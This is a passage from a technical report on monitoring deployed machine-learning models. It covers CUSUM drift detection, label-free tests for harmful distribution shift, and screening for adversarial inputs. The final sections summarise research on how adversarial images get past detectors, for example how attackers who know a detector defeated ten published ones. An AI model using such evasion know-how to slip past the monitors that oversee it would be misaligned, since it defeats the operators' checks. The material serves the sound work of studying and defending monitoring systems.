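Here X_t is the count on day t, μ₀ is the normal mean, and K is an allowance for small variations. The sum starts at zero, and the sentinel raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit H. On a normal day the allowance pulls the sum back towards zero. The sum can't go below zero, so a long run of low counts does not delay the alarm when the counts later rise.

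The operator sets K to half the smallest shift that the sentinel should detect quickly, then chooses H to get an acceptable average run length. With K = 5, the CUSUM is tuned to an increase of 10 flags a day. With H = 50, it responds to the slow rise as follows:

| Day | Expected count | Count minus 105 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 104 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 106 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 108 | 3 | 4 |
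| 5 | 110 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 112 | 7 | 16 |
| 7 | 114 | 9 | 25 |
| 8 | 116 | 11 | 36 |
| 9 | 118 | 13 | 49 |
| 10 | 120 | 15 | 64 |

The CUSUM raises the alarm on day 10, five days before the daily limit would have. It also detects the sudden fault on the first day, when the jump to 300 brings the CUSUM to 195.

The CUSUM raises the alarm sooner and also gives fewer false alarms. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives an average of 370 observations between false alarms for a chart with limits three standard deviations above and below the mean. If the counts are independent and follow a bell curve, the hospital would get a false alarm about every 740 days with only the upper limit, and about every 930 days with this CUSUM.

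Real counts may vary more than that, because bad images can arrive together, for example when one machine is out of adjustment for a morning. If the true standard deviation is 20, the daily limit of 130 will produce a false alarm about every 15 days. The hospital should estimate the standard deviation from past daily counts, not from the formula. Franck and colleagues found little or no discussion of this normal variation in the literature on concept drift.

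The CUSUM above detects only increases. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, adds a second sum for decreases. A hospital may want the second sum because a falling count could mean that the sentinel has stopped working properly.

A CUSUM can track numbers other than the count of flagged images. To detect that its patients are getting older, the hospital could track their average age or the primary model's average confidence. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing medical AI, recommends sequential methods for gradual drift and describes one that adds up MMD values from successive windows of data. This method combines a broad batch test with the CUSUM's ability to accumulate small differences.

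### Choosing the window

An operator can also average the counts over a window of w days. If the days are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 10/√w, so its alarm limit can be closer to 100. But a longer window contains more old data, which dilutes a recent change. The table shows when each method would raise an alarm, again ignoring random variation and comparing every average with the fixed mean of 100.

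| Method | Limit | Rise of 2 a day | Jump to 110 | Jump to 130 | Jump to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily count | 130 | Day 15 | Never | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| 7-day average | 111.3 | Day 9 | Never | Day 3 | Day 1 |
| 28-day average | 105.7 | Day 13 | Day 16 | Day 6 | Day 1 |
| CUSUM | 50 | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 2 | Day 1 |

The seven-day average is slightly faster than the CUSUM on the slow rise, but its expected value never reaches the limit after a jump to 110. The 28-day average detects that small jump but is slow to detect a jump to 130. The CUSUM does reasonably well on all four changes without a fixed window. After the jump to 110, random variation would take about 44 days on average to push the daily count past 130.

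Adaptive windows don't need a length set in advance. ADWIN, a common example, keeps a window of recent values and splits it at many different points into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it signals a change and drops the older values. The window grows while the stream is stable, which makes small changes easier to detect, and shrinks after a change.

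Ackerman and colleagues use a related method called a change point model. After each new value, the method tries every possible split of the stream, applies a two-sample test to the values before and after the split, and keeps the largest difference. The alarm threshold rises as the stream gets longer, to control false alarms from the repeated tests.

They trained a classifier on nine of the ten MNIST digits and monitored its confidence as images of the missing digit began to appear. The target false alarm rate was 5%. The change point model that compared whole distributions had a rate close to that, the one that compared averages had a rate of about 10%, and ordinary repeated t-tests had rates far above 5%. The change point models were fastest at detecting a sudden switch to the missing digit and slowest when its share rose gradually. They were also slow to detect a sudden change that affected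 only a quarter of the images.

### Fixed and moving baselines

All the examples so far compare new data with a fixed mean of 100. Suppose the hospital instead compares each day's count with the mean of the previous seven days, and raises an alarm if the excess reaches 30. On day 20 of the slow rise, the expected count is 140 and the previous seven days average 132, so the excess is only 8. It will still be 8 on day 100, when the sentinel is flagging 300 images a day. An overnight jump from 100 to 300 would have raised an alarm immediately.

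Random variation may still trigger an alarm at some point, but the operator would see one unusual day, not a steady increase.

A CUSUM with this moving baseline would detect the rise of 2 a day, because the expected excess of 8 is larger than the allowance of 5, but not until day 21. If the count rose by 1 a day, the expected excess would settle at 4, below the allowance, so the expected sum would stay at zero. With the fixed baseline, the same CUSUM would detect this slower rise on day 15.

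Quality control typically uses a fixed baseline, either a target or an estimate from an initial period of normal operation. The literature on concept drift more often uses the average of all observations so far, according to Franck and colleagues. This running average is safer than a seven-day average if there is enough history. After 100 normal days, it would delay the daily limit's alarm on the slow rise only from day 15 to day 17. It is riskier for a new system, because drifted observations soon make up a large part of the average.

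Batch tests involve the same choice. Seldon's KS detector can keep its reference data fixed, replace it with the most recent inputs, or use a random sample of everything it has received. Replacing the data stops repeated alarms after a harmless permanent change, such as a new scanner, but it can make slow drift look normal. A hospital could use a recent baseline to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to detect gradual changes, and update the fixed one only after someone has checked the new data.

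### Speed and false alarms

Raising the CUSUM limit reduces false alarms but slows detection, and the trade-off is usually favourable. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), which applies drift detection to radio interference, cites a classic result by Lorden for the standard case, where the distributions before and after the change are known. The time between false alarms then grows at least exponentially with the limit, while the detection delay grows only linearly.

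For the hospital, raising the limit from 50 to 60 would increase the average time between false alarms from about 930 days to about 2,500. The average time to detect a jump from 100 to 110 would increase from about 10 days to 12. Two more days may be acceptable for a slight change in image quality, but not if the primary model has started missing collapsed lungs. The hospital could run a strict limit on the daily count alongside the CUSUM, so that a severe fault still raises an alarm the same day.

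### How stream detectors compare

The hospital's figures assume that the operator knows the normal mean and variation. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 detectors in less convenient conditions. They used seven real datasets, including electricity market data and gas sensor readings, and introduced one change, either immediate or gradual, at a random point in each trial. An alarm counted as correct if it came between the start of the change and a set time after its completion.

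Most detectors performed worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones. SEED, which compares older and newer blocks of data, and STEPD, which compares recent accuracy with earlier accuracy, were the most consistent. They still outscored the other detectors on gradual changes, but their scores were noticeably lower than on sudden ones.

Twelve of the 14 detectors monitored the primary model's errors and received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, which a sentinel seldom does. The other two worked without correct answers and, as expected, did badly when the researchers changed the labels but left the inputs alone. One of them, ABCD(X), monitors the inputs directly. It ranked first on every dataset when the researchers suddenly rearranged the input columns. But it was among the worst when they removed all inputs with above-median values in one column, even though this also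 changed the inputs.

CUSUM's average rank was between 5.6 and 11.9, depending on the type of change, and the Page–Hinkley test's was between 9.7 and 13.1. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that Page–Hinkley has fundamental limitations, because tuning did not help it. But Franck and colleagues show that the two methods use equivalent statistics if they have the same baseline and allowance. The difference in rank probably comes from how the software estimates the baseline or sets the limits, so it is weak evidence of how well a CUSUM would work with a carefully measured baseline.

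### Seasonal cycles

Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled each dataset before adding a change, to remove any existing drift. This also removed daily, weekly and yearly cycles, so the benchmark does not measure how often such cycles cause false alarms.

A daily limit on flagged images could regularly raise false alarms in a hospital. Suppose the sentinel flags 88 images on a normal weekday and 130 on a normal Saturday or Sunday, when different staff take the X-rays. The average is 100 a day, but a daily limit below 130 raises an alarm every weekend. The hospital can fix this by comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays and each Sunday with earlier Sundays, or by using a seven-day average, which always includes one of each day of the week.

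Yearly cycles are harder to handle. If respiratory infections raise the expected count to 115 each winter, a CUSUM with the fixed baseline of 100 will raise an alarm on the fifth day of every winter. A seven-day moving baseline would avoid most of these alarms, but it would also miss the worn-out detector. Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier can remove the cycle and still reveal a slow rise, because a year of drift has built up between the two. However, this comparison requires at least a year of reference data, and in a sentinel's first winter the counts alone are not enough to determine whether the increase is seasonal.

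## Judging whether drift is harmful without labels

A drift test can detect a change in the inputs, but the operator usually needs to know whether the primary model is making more mistakes. Many changes do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give an example with two categories that form well-separated clusters. The first category's share of the inputs falls from 70% to 30%. A drift test would easily detect this shift, but a classifier that separates the clusters well stays accurate. They argue that alarms about such benign shifts cause delays and extra costs. A monitor should react only to a harmful shift, one that raises the error rate by more than a tolerated amount.

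The direct way to check whether drift is harmful is to compare the model's predictions with the correct answers, or labels, but these often arrive late or never. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### What inputs alone cannot reveal

Suppose a lender's model predicts that all the applicants in this table will repay their loans.

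| | Applicants' incomes | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | Half earn $30,000, half earn $60,000 | 90% |
| This year | Half earn $30,000, half earn $60,000 | 60% |

The model's error rate has risen from 10% to 40%, but its inputs, predictions and confidence are the same as before. A sentinel that receives only these is equally likely to raise an alarm in either year. If it raises a false alarm in 5% of normal years, it has a 5% chance of detecting this change. A larger sample or a better score would not help. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) make the same point in *MLDEMON* about any drift that affects only the relation between inputs and answers. They add that a monitor can also miss a change in the inputs themselves, because detecting a change in inputs made up of many numbers may require more samples than it has.

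In practice, concept drift often comes with a change in the inputs. A recession that stops people repaying loans may also change who applies for them. A sentinel could detect the new mix of applicants, but that would not be direct evidence about repayment. Any method that works without labels relies on the relation between inputs and errors staying roughly the same.

### Testing for a rise in the error rate

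Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a test for the easier case in which at least some labels arrive, perhaps after a delay:

1. Before deployment, measure the primary model's error rate on labelled reference data and calculate U, an upper confidence bound on the true rate.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable increase.
3. Whenever new labels arrive, update the average error since deployment and calculate L_t, a lower confidence bound on it.
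4. Raise an alarm if L_t > U + ε.

For example, the imagined hospital might find 100 errors in 2,000 labelled X-rays, or 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for such bounds, then gives an upper bound of about 8% on the true error rate, with 97.5% confidence. If the hospital tolerates an increase of five percentage points, the sentinel raises an alarm when the lower bound on the recent error rate exceeds 13%.

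If the hospital recalculated an ordinary confidence bound every day, the bound would eventually be wrong by chance, just as a repeated drift test would. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds wide enough to keep the probability that any of them is ever wrong below a chosen limit. The extra width is modest, because a good confidence sequence shrinks almost as fast as an ordinary interval, whose width after t observations is proportional to 1/√t.

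A false alarm can happen only if U is below the true original error rate or some L_t is above the true running average. If each of these events has a probability of at most 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long monitoring continues.

The test requires independent cases and an error measure with a fixed range, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. It makes no assumption about the kind of drift, so it can detect concept drift. If only some cases get labels, those cases have to be representative. For example, a hospital that checks only the patients who return with complaints would overestimate its error rate.

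*Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, a tutorial for the open-source Python library MAPIE, demonstrates the test on simulated data with the same 8% bound and 13% threshold. The test raised no alarm on 800 stable cases. It raised an alarm soon after an abrupt change halfway through the data, and took longer to detect a slow drift.

Averaging all errors since deployment can make the test very slow. Suppose the hospital's model has an error rate of 5% on its first 10,000 labelled cases, which then jumps to 20%. The running average does not pass 13% until more than 11,400 further cases have arrived, and the lower bound passes it later still. To reduce this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. Repeatedly starting new tests removes the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, so the operator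 has to judge the procedure by its average run length instead. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related change-detection method to harmful shifts and finds that the expected delay falls as the increase in error grows.

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses another approach, called testing by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the error rate is above the limit. The monitor raises an alarm if the gambler reaches 20 dollars. While the error rate stays within the limit, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

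Even a label that arrives promptly can mislead if people have acted on the prediction. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* discusses TREWS, a hospital warning system that reduced deaths by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. If the system correctly warns that a patient is in danger and treatment saves them, the patient's survival can make the warning look like a mistake.

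### Replacing labels with estimated errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the test for cases where no labels arrive after deployment. Instead of labels, it uses an error predictor that estimates the size of each error, called an error estimator. Estimating errors can be easier than the primary model's task. For example, if the primary model does badly on a few recognisable groups, the estimator only has to recognise those groups.

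The simplest version replaces the true errors in the original test with estimated ones and tracks their mean. It fails if the estimator gets the size of the errors wrong, which is likely after a shift. Amoukou and colleagues therefore use only the estimator's ranking of inputs. They choose one cut-off above which a true error counts as high, and another above which an estimated error causes the input to be flagged. They try a grid of cut-off pairs on labelled calibration data, keep those for which at most 20% of flagged inputs have low true errors, and choose the pair that catches the largest share of high errors.

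Suppose a model predicts house prices, and the calibration data contains 1,000 sales.

| | High error | Low error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 35 | 865 |

The estimator catches 85 of the 120 high errors, or 71%, and 15 of its 100 flags are wrong. After deployment, the sentinel can count flags but not errors. To infer a minimum number of high errors from the flags, Amoukou and colleagues assume that wrong flags make up no larger a share of all inputs than they did in the calibration data. If the estimator flags 125 of the next 1,000 houses, at most 15 of these flags are wrong, so at least 110 houses have high errors.

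They propose two tests, both of which also allow for sampling error. One compares the 110 with all 120 high errors in the calibration data, and would not raise an alarm here. The other compares the 110 with the 85 high errors the estimator caught, and might raise one. The second test is more sensitive, but its guarantee covers only the kind of errors the estimator can catch. If those become more common while other errors become rarer, the test can raise an alarm even if the total number of errors has not changed.

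### When the assumption fails

The assumption fails if more inputs arrive that look difficult but are easy for the primary model. Suppose most seaside homes in the calibration data were unusual villas, which the primary model priced badly, so the estimator learned to flag homes near the sea. A developer then sells hundreds of identical seaside flats, which the primary model prices accurately. If the estimator flags these flats, the sentinel will raise a false alarm.

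An alarm can be correct even when the assumption is violated. If the number of flags doubles from 100 to 200 and 15% are still wrong, the number of wrong flags rises from 15 to 30, which breaks the assumption. But the number of high errors caught also doubles, from 85 to 170, so an alarm would be correct.

Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption in their experiments, where they had the true errors. It held in about half the cases. In the others, the excess was often below one percentage point of all inputs, which they consider too small to matter much. If the tolerance is zero, however, even a small excess could trigger an alarm in a long stream, because the confidence bound eventually becomes tight enough. An operator could subtract a margin from the lower bound, but without labels would have to guess its size.

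The guarantee covers only false alarms. The sentinel will miss pure concept drift, because such drift leaves the number of flags unchanged. It may also miss errors on a new kind of input that the estimator wrongly rates as easy.

### How well the estimated errors worked

In the main experiment, Amoukou and colleagues used datasets of house prices, bicycle rentals, credit applications and health records. They removed parts of the training data so that the primary model would do badly on some groups, then gradually brought those groups back after deployment. The error estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variance in the true errors.

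A second experiment used US census data. For each state, the researchers trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested it on other states and years. Both experiments used the more sensitive of the two tests, called the quantile version here. Power is the share of harmful shifts that a method detects, and the false discovery proportion is the share of its alarms that are false.

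| | Quantile version | Mean version |
|---|---|---|
| Four datasets, power | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Four datasets, false discovery proportion | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Census, power | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Census, false discovery proportion | 0.019 | 0.19 |
| Census, average delay after the shift | 427 people | 1,645 people |

The quantile version's advantage on the four datasets is hard to measure exactly because harm was defined differently for each version. A shift was harmful for a version if that version's test would have raised an alarm when run on the true errors. Of the 7,273 shifts, 2,971 were harmful for the quantile version and 1,218 for the mean version. On the health records, the mean version had slightly higher power.

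The census results are probably closer to what an operator should expect, because nobody designed those shifts to create recognisable groups of errors. The quantile version missed about half the harmful shifts, but its alarms were almost always right. The experiment counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

### Disagreement among plausible models

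Another way to look for harmful drift without labels is to compare the primary model with other models that fit the training data equally well. If they all make the same prediction for a new input, the training data probably determines the correct prediction. If they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, possibly the primary model.

Detectron, a method from 2022, trains a new classifier for each batch of recent inputs. The classifier is trained to agree with the primary model on the training data and disagree with it as often as possible on the batch. An unusually high rate of disagreement triggers an alarm. Amoukou and colleagues compared Detectron with their own method on the health records, where the first 1,300 cases had no shift. In 1,700 trials with batches of 1,000, Detectron raised 1,493 alarms, all of them false, and their method raised none. With larger batches, which included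 shifted data, Detectron detected more harmful shifts, but most of its alarms were false.

| Cases in the batch | Detectron, power | Detectron, false discoveries | Error estimator, power | Error estimator, false discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.96 | 61% | 0.40 | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.98 | 60% | 0.63 | 2% |
| 8,593 | 0.98 | 60% | 0.74 | 4% |

Disagreement between two classifiers can cause a false alarm even when the primary model is always right. The inputs may move to a region that the training data did not cover, while the primary model remains correct there. A second classifier can match the primary model on the old data and contradict it on the new data, because nothing in the training data rules out the wrong answers.

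Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present a cheaper method, D3M, which needs neither retraining nor the training data once the model is in use. It works in three stages:

1. **Train.** The builder gives the primary model a Bayesian last layer, which produces a range of plausible category scores for each input instead of a single set. The model's normal prediction averages over this range.
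2. **Calibrate.** The sentinel takes a random batch of normal inputs and draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for it. It records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the normal predictions, then repeats this for 1,000 batches.
3. **Deploy.** It calculates the same maximum for a batch of recent inputs and raises an alarm if the result is in the top 10% of the calibration values.

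The alternatives differ only in the last layer and would mostly agree with one another. To get more variety, D3M draws each label at random according to the predicted probabilities. If a category has a probability of 60%, for example, about 40% of the draws will be other categories. The disagreement rate therefore depends heavily on the model's confidence, and a shift that leaves the model confidently wrong may not raise the rate.

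Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart disease records from new hospitals, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and images of lymph node tissue from a new hospital. The table gives the share of batches each method flagged.

| | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 | D3M, 200 | Detectron, 50 | Black-box shift detection, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 69% | 99% | 82% | 46% |
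| New CIFAR-10 images | 40% | 74% | 99% | 83% | 12% |
| Lymph node tissue | 89% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 87% |

D3M could detect these shifts almost every time with 200 unlabelled inputs, but its results with small batches were erratic. For heart disease with 50 inputs, the standard deviation between training runs was 33 percentage points. The averages are also optimistic, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings partly by how well D3M detected the shifts in question, which an operator cannot do for a shift that has not happened yet. They also left out runs in which D3M flagged too many normal batches, but an operator could do the same before deployment.

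The researchers also tested whether D3M ignores harmless change, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The primary model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. Its accuracy was about the same in later years as in the period it was trained on, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a rising share of patients over 85, accuracy fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change.

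### What disagreement proves

D3M provably has a low false alarm rate under harmless shifts, but in the proof, a shift counts as harmful if some accurate alternative model disagrees with the primary model more often than before, even if the primary model is right every time. The guarantee therefore does not cover the false alarm that Amoukou and colleagues describe.

Nguyen and colleagues try to close this gap by proving that disagreement and real harm are equivalent under certain conditions, including no concept drift. Their proof that more errors mean more disagreement is sound if the true rule is among the models considered. When the primary model's errors increase, the true rule is an accurate alternative that disagrees with it more often. To prove the converse, they require disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new data. Disagreement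 can never rise that much, because this distance is the most by which the probability of any event can change. The proof therefore does not establish that more disagreement means more errors.

D3M can also miss harmful drift. If the primary model is poorly trained, the plausible alternatives may disagree with it as much on normal data as on shifted data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M's detection rate then stays close to its false alarm rate, however many inputs it receives. They recommend making the primary model as accurate as possible on normal data, which leaves fewer plausible alternatives.

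### Adding a few true labels

A small number of true labels removes the need to trust an error estimator or a disagreement score. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many synthetic ones, which a second model supplies. They estimate the primary model's error rate at each time step as:

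η × (average synthetic error on unlabelled inputs) + (average true error − η × average synthetic error on labelled inputs)

The synthetic error is the error the primary model would have if the second model's labels were correct. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on those labels.

Suppose the hospital has 1,500 unlabelled and 100 labelled recent X-rays. The primary model's predictions differ from the synthetic labels on 12% of the unlabelled images. On the labelled images, they differ from the synthetic labels on 10% but are actually wrong on 15%, so the synthetic labels understate the error rate by five percentage points. With η = 1, the corrected estimate is 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%.

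The correction is right on average even if the second model is bad, provided that the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues use the corrected estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and keep its false alarm guarantee. Their method can also detect pure concept drift, because the true labels would change while the synthetic ones would not, and the correction would grow.

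In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones. The first task was to monitor an image classifier as the images became noisier, and the second was to monitor a small language model as its questions became harder.

| Time step | Error rate passes the limit | Alarm with true and synthetic labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 600 | about 760 | about 800 |
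| Language model | 280 | about 500 | about 530 |

The synthetic labels therefore shortened the delay by about 20% for the images and 12% for the language model. On the image task, Zhang and colleagues also tested a monitor from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* that uses no labels after deployment. This monitor, designed to cover models that keep adjusting themselves to new data, raised no alarm during the test. All these methods were allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is lenient. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

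The benefit depends on how closely the synthetic errors track the true ones. Using synthetic errors also widens the range of values each estimate can take, which loosens the confidence bound, so poor synthetic labels can be worse than none. In the language model test with η fixed at 1, the alarm came at step 528 with labels from the weakest model, almost no better than with true labels alone, and at step 461 with labels from GPT-4.1. Choosing η from recent data moved the alarms to steps 509 and 450.

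### Deciding when to buy labels

When labels cost money, an operator also has to decide when to ask for them. A hospital could pay a radiologist to check 20 X-rays every day, but most of that work would be wasted while nothing changes. It could instead wait for a drift alarm, but then it would never check for drift that doesn't show up in the inputs.

Ginart and colleagues combine the two in a method called MLDemon. It calculates an anomaly score for the recent inputs, for example by comparing the primary model's latest confidence values with slightly older ones. It then ranks the score against all earlier scores and converts the rank into a labelling rate, so it requests labels more often when the inputs are more unusual. The budget sets the maximum rate. The minimum rate depends on how large an error in the accuracy estimate the operator will tolerate, and it applies even when the inputs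 look normal. If the operator only needs to know whether accuracy is above some limit, MLDemon also requests fewer labels when its estimate is far from that limit.

Ginart and colleagues tested MLDemon on eight streams, including spam emails, typing patterns and face recognition images in which a growing share of people wore masks. They compared it with two alternatives, one that collected labels on a fixed schedule and another, Request-and-Reverify, that collected them only when the anomaly score passed a threshold. They used three measures of monitoring error on each stream, across a range of labelling budgets. MLDemon did best in 19 of the 24 comparisons, even though the alternatives used their best settings. When labels were few, its accuracy estimates had about 20% less error than Request-and-Reverify's for the same number of labels.

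Request-and-Reverify did slightly better where the anomaly score was very informative, because it used no labels for routine checks. But in seven comparisons its result was at least 90% worse than the best method's. Ginart and colleagues also proved that it has no useful worst-case guarantee, whichever anomaly detector it uses. If accuracy falls while the score stays low, it never requests the labels that would reveal the drop. In the worst case, MLDemon does about as well as the fixed schedule, and no method can do much better.

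Routine checks need many labels if the operator wants a precise estimate. In the worst case, the required labelling rate grows with the speed of the drift and with the inverse cube of the tolerated error, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Halving the tolerated error therefore takes about eight times as many labels. In the experiments, MLDemon estimated accuracy from only the latest 15 labels. For a model that is 90% accurate, such an estimate has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so it can reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a small one.

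MLDemon also assumes that an expert can supply a correct label almost immediately. This is reasonable for X-rays, which a radiologist can reread the same day, but a lender can't know today whether a new borrower will repay in three years. Until some loans reach that point, the lender has only indirect evidence from an error estimator or a disagreement score, and neither can detect a change that doesn't show up in the applicants' data.

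## Screening for adversarial inputs

An adversarial input differs from drift because a person chooses it. A hospital's new scanner changes its X-rays, but not in order to evade the sentinel, so tests on past changes give some idea of how well the sentinel will detect the next one. An attacker can look for an alteration that the sentinel misses, so a detection rate measured on one set of attacks may not hold for the next. The false positive rate means the same for attacks as for drift, because it depends only on normal inputs.

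Most of the research concerns images. The attacker starts with an image that the primary model classifies correctly and makes a small change that leads to a wrong answer. Researchers usually limit the size of the change using one of two distances. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any number in the image. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see.

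Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, argue that any meaningful discussion of security needs a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. A sentinel's security depends heavily on what the attacker knows about it. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, distinguish three levels of this knowledge. An attacker with no knowledge of the detector attacks only the primary model. One with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and the features it uses, and has to estimate the rest. One with perfect knowledge also has access to the detector's architecture, training data and output.

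### Detector designs and their assumptions

One design gives the classifier an extra category for attacks. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues used it in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017). They trained a classifier on normal data, altered the training inputs to fool it, then trained a new classifier on the original and altered inputs, with the altered ones labelled "outlier". This design assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the training data.

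On MNIST's handwritten digits, the new classifier labeled more than 99% of images as outliers when the attack shifted every pixel slightly, and 84% when it changed only some pixels. It mislabeled about 0.5% of normal images as outliers. The detector's success depended on which attack it had trained on. When trained only on attacks that changed some pixels, it detected 97% of moderate-strength attacks that shifted every pixel, but when trained only on attacks that shifted every pixel, it detected less than 10% of those that changed some pixels. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that later work defeated their approach with stronger attacks.

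A detector can also take the classifier's hidden-layer activations as input, on the assumption that an attack leaves a recognisable trace in them. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to a classifier and trained it to tell normal images from altered ones. It also detected attacks similar to, or weaker than, those in its training data. But the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a detector network that missed attacks of a different strength from those it had trained on, especially weaker ones.

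A hidden-layer detector also depends on one particular classifier. If the operator replaces the classifier, the activations change and the detector may stop working. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps the part of the detector that analyses relations between layers and retrains only the part that reads the new classifier's activations. Overall, this worked better than training a new detector from scratch, but training from scratch was competitive when very little data was available.

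Another design compares the primary model's predictions before and after simplifying the input. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reduce the number of colour levels or smooth out differences between neighbouring pixels. If g is the primary model and q the simplification, the anomaly score is the size of the difference between the two sets of output probabilities:

s(x) = ‖g(x) − g(q(x))‖

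Suppose the simplification q reduces 256 brightness levels to 8, so that each new level covers 32 old ones. If an attacker raises a pixel from 100 to 106, q removes the change because both values fall in the band from 96 to 127. The design assumes that simplification changes the prediction substantially for adversarial images but hardly at all for normal ones.

Xu and colleagues combined several simplifications and detected 98% of attacks on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false positives. None of the eleven attacks they tested was designed to evade the detector. These detection rates are also averages, and the rates for individual attacks vary widely. *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2018) lists the method's detection rates on CIFAR-10 as 21% for one attack and 89% for another.

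Monteiro and colleagues instead compare the outputs of two classifiers that have different architectures and were trained independently on the same task. They assume that an alteration that fools one classifier will affect the other differently. A third model uses both sets of output probabilities to predict whether the input is an attack. It detected 91% to 97% of four kinds of attack on CIFAR-10.

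Other researchers try to make that assumption more plausible. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) trains several models to agree on normal images and disagree on randomly altered ones. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) pairs the classifier with a model trained in a fundamentally different way, by comparing images with one another. However, Serban and colleagues note that adversarial inputs often transfer between quite different kinds of model. Each attack in Monteiro's tests also targeted only one of the two classifiers, so the tests do not cover attacks on both at once.

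Testing a detector on attacks missing from its training data is a harder test, but it still does not show whether the detector can withstand attacks designed to evade it. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on one family of attacks and found that it also worked on four others. The paper tests attacks designed around the detector separately.

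### Detecting an attack in a batch

Grosse and colleagues also tried to detect attacks in batches. They used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the two-sample test described earlier, to compare the raw inputs with normal data at a 5% significance level. They ran the test 200 times for each batch size and counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 tests flagged it.

Batches of 50 altered inputs were enough to detect the attack in most combinations of attack and dataset. On MNIST, an attack that changed about 20 pixels per image took 100 images to detect. Another, which changed about one pixel per image, went undetected even in batches of 500.

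The test could detect that a batch contained adversarial images but not identify which ones, so an operator would not know which to block. Detection also became less reliable when Grosse and colleagues mixed normal images into the batch.

Some researchers argue that adversarial inputs must follow a different distribution from the training data, since the classifier would otherwise get them right, so a test with enough inputs will find the difference. Even if this is true, the argument doesn't limit how many inputs the test might need.

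Many published detectors failed when researchers re-tested them against attackers who took the detector into account. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a study in which all ten detectors failed such tests.

### Tramèr's theorem

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that detecting that an image has been altered is in one sense as hard as working out what the original showed, although detection seems easier. This equivalence holds only up to a factor of two in the size of the alteration, and it ignores differences in computation time.

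In the theorem, a "detector" is the primary model and the sentinel together. For each input, it either returns a label or rejects the input. Let d be a way of measuring the distance between two inputs, and ε the largest distance an attacker may move an input. Tramèr defines three error rates:

- The **risk** is the share of normal inputs that do not get the correct label. Rejecting a normal input counts as an error.
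- The **robust risk at distance ε** applies to a classifier that cannot reject anything. It is the share of normal inputs x for which at least one input within ε of x gets a wrong label.
- The **robust risk with detection at distance ε** is the share of normal inputs x for which the detector fails to label x correctly, or gives a wrong label to at least one input within ε of x instead of rejecting it.

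Suppose a detector has risk α, and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. Tramèr proved that one can then build a classifier that never rejects an input and has risk at most α and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2.

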